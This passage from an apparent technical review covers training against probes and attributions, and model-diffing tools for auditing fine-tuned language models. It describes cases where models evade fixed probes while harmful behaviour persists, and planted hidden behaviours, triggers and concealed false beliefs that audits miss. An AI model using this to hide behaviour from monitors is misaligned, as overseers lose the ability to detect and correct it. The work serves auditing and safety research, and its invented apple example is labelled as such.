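They also used reinforcement learning on the whole response to reward accurate statements. The final-line score stayed at 0.51, while answer accuracy during training rose from 63% to 79%. A model can earn this reward by ignoring the suggestion, because "none" is then a true statement. This version differed from the method of Cheah and colleagues in several ways, so it doesn't test their results. But it shows how rewarding a faithful account can change a model's behaviour without improving the account.

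### Fixed and refitted probes

Developers can also train on a readout of the model's activations instead of its words. A probe is a small classifier that uses these activations to predict a property of the response, such as dishonesty. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) used probe scores as a training loss to make models more honest and less willing to help with harmful requests. A second loss kept their responses to ordinary requests close to those of the original models.

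With a fixed probe, the loss fell to zero while the harmful behaviour persisted. The activations for harmful and harmless responses had shifted together past the probe's boundary. Suppose harmful responses score 1 and harmless ones −1, with the boundary at 0. If training subtracts 3 from both, the scores become −2 and −4, so the probe flags neither, even though they are still 2 apart.

Refitting the probe after each update moved the boundary with the activations, and the behaviour improved. The honesty score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe, and general abilities stayed close to their original level. New probes trained afterwards could still detect both properties almost as well as before. They could also detect harmfulness after training with a fixed probe, so the information remained in the activations.

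The new behaviour was not always what developers would want. Models trained against harmfulness rarely refused outright, and often reinterpreted the request or produced disrupted text. It is an open question whether probes stay informative under stronger optimisation. Wehner and Fritz (2025) found in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* that this depends on the training method. Probes remained accurate when used to choose between pairs of responses, but models partly evaded them under supervised fine-tuning with a probe penalty.

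### The parallel with guided attributions

A fixed probe used in training plays a similar role to the guided attribution in an explanation penalty. Training can satisfy either one without changing the model's behaviour. A different readout may still reveal what the first one now misses, as non-guided attributions did in the sentiment classifiers.

A probe fails when the activations move away from the boundary it learned earlier, and developers can then refit it. Attributions such as input gradients and attention weights have nothing to refit, because training recomputes them from the current model at every step. They miss evidence because their formulas cover only part of the computation. To capture that evidence, developers would have to change the formulas or add other attributions to the penalty.

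Refitting the probe also requires labels for the property it should detect. People can label a response as honest or dishonest, but human rationales record which words should matter, which may differ from the words the model used. Counterfactual labels are closer to what is needed because they record whether the answer depends on a particular part of the input. They can still become outdated as the model's behaviour changes, although results from Guo and colleagues suggest old labels can remain useful for training when the change is small.

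## Detecting side effects before deployment

Developers can find out what an explanation penalty has changed by training comparison models without the penalty and measuring all the models in the same way. Neither a heat map nor a language model's description of itself reliably shows these changes.

### The comparison models

An untreated twin should share the penalised model's learning rate and stopping rule as well as its design, data and random seed. Mehrpanah and colleagues found that the learning rate alone can make heat maps more or less stable. The stopping rule matters because logits tend to grow during training, so a model that trains for longer may be more confident for that reason alone. If the same rule stops the two models at different steps, developers can also save a copy of the twin at the step where the penalised model stopped.

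The twins also need as much tuning as the penalised model. Trying six values of λ and keeping the best gives the penalised model six chances to do well on the validation data, while a twin trained with one configuration gets one.

Comparing a model with its twin shows that the penalty changed something, but not which part of the penalty caused the change. Developers need two kinds of control to find out. The first keeps the penalty but replaces the human rationales with random or irrelevant ones of the same size. If the side effect remains, it doesn't depend on which features people marked. Shrestha and colleagues used this kind of control and found that using irrelevant image regions as rationales raised accuracy as much as using relevant ones.

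Random masks need care because, if every photograph has its object in the middle, a mask borrowed from another photograph still covers most of the object. A smoothness prior has no masks to replace, but developers can penalise differences between randomly paired pixels instead of neighbouring ones.

The other control replaces the explanation penalty with ordinary regularisation, such as weight decay or label smoothing, to test whether regularisation in general would have had the same effect. The strengths of the two methods can't be compared directly, so developers have to match them by a measured result. For example, they can raise the weight decay until the logits are as small as the penalised model's, then see which other changes come with smaller logits.

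### How many seeds

Two runs of the same training produce different models because the random starting weights and the order of the examples vary. Suppose the average logit length is 3.4, 3.6 and 3.9 in three penalised models, and 5.7, 6.0 and 6.4 in their unpenalised twins. The groups don't overlap, but six models are too few to rule out chance.

A permutation test counts how many ways of assigning the labels "penalised" and "twin" would give a gap at least as large as the one observed. There are 20 ways to label three of the six models "penalised", and only the true labelling and its reverse give a gap this large. The two-sided p-value is therefore 2/20 = 0.10, the lowest possible with three runs per group. With five runs per group, there are 252 ways, and the lowest possible p-value is 2/252 = 0.008.

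This calculation assumes that any model could have had any label. Models trained with matched seeds form pairs, and if the seed affects both members of a pair, labels can validly be swapped only within pairs. Three pairs then allow 2³ = 8 labellings, and five allow 2⁵ = 32.

| Runs per group | Lowest p-value, unpaired | Lowest p-value, paired by seed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.008 | 0.063 |
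| 6 | 0.002 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 0.0002 | 0.008 |

Pairing can still help, because it removes the variation that the two members share. Developers should choose the test before they see the results.

Measuring several properties makes a false alarm more likely. With six measurements, a simple correction divides the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by six, giving 0.0083. Reaching that threshold takes at least five unpaired runs per group, or eight pairs, which may cost too much for a large language model. With fewer runs, developers can still report how large a difference is relative to the spread between twins, but they can't rule out chance.

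### Six measurements on an invented model

The model and results in this example are invented. The model classifies photographs of apples as sound or bruised. In the training photographs, a paper sticker lies beside 90% of the bruised apples and 10% of the sound ones, so the model can use the sticker as a shortcut. The developers mark everything except the apple as irrelevant and train with the "right for the right reasons" loss. They train eight models of each kind with matched seeds, and tune the weight decay to match the penalised models' logit length. The table gives averages.

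| Measurement | Untreated twins | Penalty | Penalty with random masks | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary photographs | 95% | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| Length of centred logits | 6.0 | 3.6 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| ECE before refitting the temperature | 0.030 | 0.015 | 0.014 | 0.015 |
| ECE after refitting | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.010 |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 31% | 39% | 38% | 33% |
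| Accuracy under AutoAttack | 0% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Share of input gradient on the apple | 52% | 87% | 51% | 53% |
| Share on the apple when covering patches | 55% | 64% | 55% | 56% |
| Accuracy with stickers swapped | 58% | 72% | 63% | 62% |
| CKA with twins that have other seeds | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.85 |

The measurements are listed roughly from least work to most. Researchers have already applied four of them (calibration, attacks, non-guided attributions and masked inputs) to models trained with gradient penalties, attribution priors or attention supervision. Logit length and layer similarity come from other research.

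**Logits.** This measurement needs one pass through each model. For each image, the developers subtract the average logit, which removes any shared offset, and compute the length of the remaining vector. An average length well outside the twins' range signals a change of scale. In the example, the average length falls from 6.0 to 3.6. It falls to 3.7 with random masks, so the drop doesn't depend on what people marked.

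The developers can't tell from an average whether all the logits shrank by the same factor, so they plot one model's centred logits against a twin's and fit a line. The slope equals the correlation between the two sets of logits times the ratio of their spreads. Two ordinary twins with different seeds might have equal spreads and a correlation of 0.9, which gives a slope of 0.9 even though neither is less confident than the other.

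If the penalised model's slope is 0.54 and its correlation with the twin is also 0.9, the change of scale is 0.54/0.9 = 0.6, which matches the fall from 6.0 to 3.6. A correlation well below 0.9 would mean the penalty had changed something besides the scale. But neither the length nor the slope shows whether the model relies on the apple or the sticker.

**Calibration.** The penalty halves the expected calibration error (ECE), from 0.030 to 0.015, but only by rescaling the models' confidence. Refitting the temperature would have improved the twins just as much, since the twins and the penalised models have the same ECE after refitting. The best temperature is 1.5 for the twins and 0.9 for the penalised models, again a factor of 0.6.

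The warning sign is a gap that remains after refitting. Even if no gap remains, the model's confidence may distinguish right answers from wrong ones less well than before. An average over all photographs can also hide poor calibration in a small group, such as bruised apples without a sticker.

**Weak and strong attacks.** Under the one-step attack FGSM, accuracy is 31% for the twins and 39% for the penalised models. Under AutoAttack, a stronger attack, it is 0% and 1%. A gain that disappears under a stronger attack is a warning sign, whether or not gradient masking caused it, and developers shouldn't call these models robust. Both attacks make many tiny changes to pixels, so they can miss weaknesses to larger natural changes, such as blur.

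Attribution maps that were not guided during training provide a check on the one that was. The penalty raises the share of the input gradient on the apple from 52% to 87%, but the share measured by covering one patch of the photograph at a time rises only from 55% to 64%. When the guided map improves much more than the others, as Ferreira and colleagues found with top-layer attention, the map has probably improved more than the model's use of evidence. If the patches form a 14 by 14 grid, the covering method needs 196 passes per photograph. None of these maps can separate the apple's shape from a colour cast over the whole picture.

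For this test, the developers prepare new photographs with stickers beside the sound apples and none beside the bruised ones. The twins get 58% of these photographs right and the penalised models 72%, so the penalty has reduced the models' reliance on the stickers without eliminating it. The controls get 63% and 62%, so about five points of the 14-point improvement would have come without the human masks, and the other nine seem to depend on them.

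A large drop in accuracy when the shortcut moves is the clearest sign that the model relies on it. The developers can also test the apple and the sticker separately and compute the foreground preference. But the model may react to the editing itself, such as the grey square used to cover a sticker, so they should also cover an equally large piece of bare table and see how the model responds. They can only test shortcuts that someone has thought of.

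**Layer similarity.** Centred kernel alignment (CKA) takes little computation, but its result is the hardest to interpret because even two ordinary twins don't score 1. The eight twins form 28 pairs, whose scores range from 0.82 to 0.90 and average 0.86. The developers compare each penalised model with the seven twins that don't share its seed, since a shared seed could make two models more alike.

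Those scores average 0.78, which is a warning because it is below the twins' whole range. The average is 0.79 with random masks and 0.85 with weight decay, so the gradient penalty seems to have changed the layer in a way that smaller logits don't explain. Each model appears in several pairs, so a permutation test has to relabel whole models rather than individual scores. A score within the twins' range would not have shown that the layer was unaffected, because CKA gives little weight to directions with low variance.

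Based on these results, the developers could release the apple model with its own temperature and a warning about stickers, but they would have no basis for claiming that it resists attacks. Anyone who reuses its hidden layers for another task should run new tests on that task.

### Comparing what two language models write

The six measurements cover only known kinds of side effect, but a language model can change in tone, honesty or subject matter, and nobody can list all the possibilities in advance. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) defines side-effect misalignment as a change in safety-relevant behaviour that is not part of the fine-tuning data's explicit objective. Researchers can discover such a change only by evaluating the finished model. The paper criticises earlier studies of models' self-descriptions for testing only behaviours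 that researchers had deliberately trained in.

Model diffing looks for such changes by comparing two models without a fixed list of questions. The simplest methods need only the text that the models write. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, use this procedure:

1. group similar prompts and have both models answer them;
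2. show pairs of answers from one group, typically 20, to a third language model, which proposes a difference;
3. have another language model score new answers by how well they fit the proposed difference, without knowing who wrote them;
4. keep the difference only if the scores separate the two models, after a correction that limits the expected share of false findings to 5%.

One test compared a model instructed to adopt one of 36 personas with the same model without the instruction. Using prompts about other personas, the method identified the correct persona in all four runs for each of the 36. A change produced by training may be harder to find than one produced by an instruction.

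They also compared a Llama model before and after other researchers' editing method had changed ten facts in it. Yes-or-no questions showed almost no difference, but in longer answers the edited model often drifted to politics in Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union. One of the edits concerned Albania's capital. Another model had been trained to forget Harry Potter. On prompts about personality and values, the method proposed 135 differences, and none passed the test. On prompts about particular people and things, about 10 of 50 passed, and the model gave vaguer and less accurate answers. Developers who used only the personality prompts would have missed this damage.

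*Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared a similar method with one that uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction, or feature, stands for one concept. A separate reader model with a sparse autoencoder processed the two models' answers, and the method picked the features that were active more often on one model's answers than on the other's.

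The two methods were about equally good at finding differences that held on new prompts, but the simple one described them in more general terms. For example, when a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables, the simple method reported more tables, while the sparse method reported more pipe and hyphen characters.

Both methods missed the planted change in a Gemma model that researchers had trained to assume its user is female. They instead reported shorter, less detailed answers and occasional garbled output, which were real side effects of the fine-tuning. The assumption never appeared in words in the sampled answers, and few of the prompts could have elicited it. Developers therefore need prompts that could elicit the suspected behaviour, or a method that examines more than the model's text.

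### Comparing activations

Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving Your MNEME*, compare activations. Their method, MNEME, runs about 200 million tokens of general text through a model before and after fine-tuning, and trains a crosscoder on the activations from one layer. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder with one set of feature strengths and two dictionaries:

activation before ≈ Σⱼ zⱼbⱼ

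activation after ≈ Σⱼ zⱼfⱼ

Here zⱼ is the strength of feature j at a point in the text, and is zero for most features. The vectors bⱼ and fⱼ are the feature's directions in the two models. If fⱼ is much shorter than bⱼ, fine-tuning has probably weakened the feature. A language model then describes each feature from the passages that activate it most.

The table compares MNEME's accuracy with that of simple guesses. The guesses are random in the first row. In the other rows, GPT-4o picked the likely changes based on a description of the fine-tuning subject.

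| Change to the model | What MNEME had to identify | MNEME | Guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning of dangerous knowledge, three models | School and university subjects that got worse | 92–98% | 47% |
| Training on insecure code | Harmful behaviour unrelated to code | 68.2% | 27.9% |
| Training on ten examples of absolute obedience | Harmful behaviour | 82.2% | 37.1% |
| Training on ordinary instructions | Harmful behaviour | 92.9% | 94.1% |

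The paper's introduction gives lower figures for two of these tests, 50% for insecure code and 85% for ordinary instructions. The scoring also makes the results hard to judge. For insecure code, MNEME made no false alarms, and its accuracy was below 100% and equal to the share of real changes it found. This is possible only if the test contained no unchanged cases, so a method that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The scores for the other two kinds of fine-tuning fit the same pattern.

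A separate test on the insecure-code model is more informative. The model had got worse at 91.5% of the academic subjects that MNEME flagged, but MNEME found only 63% of all the subjects where the model had declined. It could help developers decide what to test next, but it couldn't rule out side effects.

An ordinary crosscoder can miss a small change because it can use only a few features at a time. It spends most of them on what the two models have in common, since this lowers its error most. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, reserve 80% of the dictionary for differences. They add a loss that makes these features account for the change in activations:

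extra loss = ‖(activation after − activation before) − Σⱼ zⱼ(fⱼ − bⱼ)‖²

The sum covers only the reserved features. The training text includes answers written by the two models so that small changes are easier to find.

Researchers tested Delta-Crosscoder and older crosscoders on ten language models with planted behaviours, such as false beliefs about baking or a secret word. For each one, they took the three features that differed most between the models and checked them by steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the activations while the model writes. Delta-Crosscoder found a feature linked to the planted behaviour in all ten models, while the older crosscoders found one in four to six.

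The paper calls each failure to find such a feature a false positive, so its reported rate of 0% is actually a miss rate. To check for false alarms, the team compared two identical copies of a model and found no meaningful differences, but this is an easy test. Models trained with different seeds differ even without the penalty, and a useful method should not attribute those differences to the penalty.

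### Comparing logits

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, need only the logits. For each possible next token v after a text x, they subtract the logit before fine-tuning from the logit after it:

Δᵥ(x) = logit after − logit before

With the recommended settings, the method records the 100 tokens whose logits rose most at each of 30 positions in each of 1,000 ordinary texts. The tokens that appear most often in these lists are clues to what the model learned.

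Kocher and colleagues applied Diff Mining to a Llama model with 70 billion parameters that researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI reward models prefer, and then to hide them. One was that recipes score better if they contain chocolate. Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of these beliefs, including "chocolate". However, Kocher and colleagues already knew the beliefs when they matched tokens to them. An auditor who saw only "decimal" or "math" would still have to work out what had changed.

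The choice of text also matters. Spanish and multilingual texts produced colour words, which pointed to a belief about answers in Spanish. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than an activation-based method did at every proportion tested of unrelated text in the planted training data. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues, 2026) also compares only output scores. Its method amplifies the difference between two models while generating text, and reportedly recovers planted facts better than methods with access to the models' internals.

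An explanation penalty could distort Diff Mining's results by changing the scale of the logits. Suppose three tokens have logits of 4, 1 and −3 in the twin, and the penalty halves them to 2, 0.5 and −1.5. The differences are −2, −0.5 and +1.5, so the least likely token's logit rises most, although only the scale has changed. If the penalty doubled the logits, the most likely token's logit would rise most. Developers can avoid this by first dividing the penalised model's logits by the fitted change of scale. A shared offset causes no problem, because it shifts every logit equally.

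### Using the twin as the starting point

These methods usually compare a fine-tuned model with the model it started from. For an explanation penalty, that comparison would mix the penalty's effects with those of ordinary fine-tuning. Developers should instead compare the penalised model with one fine-tuned in the same way but without the penalty.

In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) planted hidden behaviours that a trigger in the prompt switches on. For each one, they also trained a control model on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers. Two of their results looked like successful detections when compared only with the starting model, but the controls showed that they were not. In one of them, a method ranked the trigger highly in the model with the hidden behaviour but just as highly in the control, so it had picked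 up the content of the training prompts rather than the hidden behaviour.

Developers tested all of these model-diffing tools on unlearning, edited facts, planted behaviours and ordinary fine-tuning, so the tools' success rates may not carry over to a model trained with a loss on its own explanations. That training may spread small changes over many features, whereas a planted behaviour can depend on only one or two.

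### Locating a change by stitching layers

Once developers know that a model has changed, they can use layer stitching to look for the layers responsible. They join the lower layers of one model to the upper layers of another and test the result. If the change appears whenever the lower layers come from the penalised model, those layers probably cause it. Moving the join up or down narrows the search.

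In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) studied post-training, the stages that turn a raw language model into an assistant. Laubrock asked models whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. Probes of the models' activations could distinguish the two, but the models often failed to do so in their answers, and post-training made the answers worse on average. In the two models with saved versions from every stage, Laubrock used stitching to trace the change to the early layers.

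The location of the responsible weights depended on the task. Post-training improved the models' judgments of whether negated statements were true, and the weights responsible for this were in the middle layers. Laubrock also cites work that stitched together the lower and upper layers of raw and post-trained models and found that the effect of changed upper layers can depend on changes lower down. Developers therefore shouldn't assume that the effects of stitched layers simply add up.

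Stitching can show whether a penalty shrank the readout or flattened the features beneath it, which no test of inputs and outputs can do. In the earlier example with two hidden units, three penalised networks computed the same function, but swapping their layers distinguishes them. All three had a gradient of 0.2 for the second input, compared with 1 for the twin.

| Penalised network | Gradient by itself | Its features, twin's readout | Twin's features, its readout |
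|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller readout | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Flatter features | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Some of each | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The swap works only if corresponding units have the same role in both networks. This is plausible for two models fine-tuned from the same starting point, but networks trained from different random weights arrange their units differently. Joining those networks requires an extra fitted layer, which could hide the change that developers are looking for. Developers can measure how much damage the joining itself does by first stitching together two matching models that had ordinary training.

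### Checking the tools

A crosscoder or sparse autoencoder is a trained network, so its features depend on the random seed used to train it. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), 91.8% of the features in a dictionary of 512 had a match in a second dictionary trained with another seed, but only 54.5% did in a dictionary of 32,768. MNEME's dictionaries have about 100,000 features or more. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compares 21 training runs for each layer of GPT-2, an early language model, and finds more reproducible features in the deeper layers.

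Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a sparse autoencoder can score well on the usual tests even if it splits one of the network's features into several. They also cite a study in which sparse autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored almost as well on several common tests as fully trained ones. A convincing description of a feature is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it.

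Developers can retrain the dictionary and keep only the differences that reappear. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) includes such a check on a model that handles images and text. After retraining with a new seed and data order, the average cosine similarity between corresponding features in the two runs was 0.93. Nearly all the features kept the same position in the dictionary, which suggests that both runs began from the same starting dictionary. If so, this was an easier test than training two dictionaries independently.

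Simpler measurements can fail as well. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes six failures that each produced a believable number. One involved a score for how much a direction in a layer overlaps with the model's moral concepts. Testing directions known to represent moral concepts revealed the problem. At one position in the prompt, they scored 0.40 to 0.47, below the 0.557 threshold for random directions, so a low score there was not evidence that a direction was unrelated to morality.

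Another of these failures affects measurements of layer geometry. In Qwen2.5-7B, a few activation dimensions were so much larger than the rest that the effective dimension was 1.0. It rose to 39 after Reblitz-Richardson scaled every dimension to the same variance. A penalty could change most of such a layer while barely changing the unscaled effective dimension. CKA has the same weakness, so developers should compute both measures with and without this scaling. The evidence for the six failures comes from four models in one research programme, and each failure appeared in only one or two of those models.

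How a model was trained also affects how easy it is to interpret. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to plant three harmless behaviours, such as a preference for Italian food, in 61 small language models. They tried to make each behaviour equally frequent across methods, but the success of four interpretability tools at identifying the behaviour still varied widely. Models that learned it as part of a normal training stage were often harder to interpret than models fine-tuned on it afterwards. Another 96 models that learned their behaviour from other models' answers were generally much harder to interpret.

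Success rates on planted behaviours may therefore overstate how often a tool finds side effects that nobody planted. An explanation penalty might also make a model easier or harder to read. To check, developers can train the same small, known change into copies of the penalised model and its twin, and see whether the tool finds it in both. If it finds the change only in the twin, a clean result for the penalised model is weak evidence that the model has no side effects.
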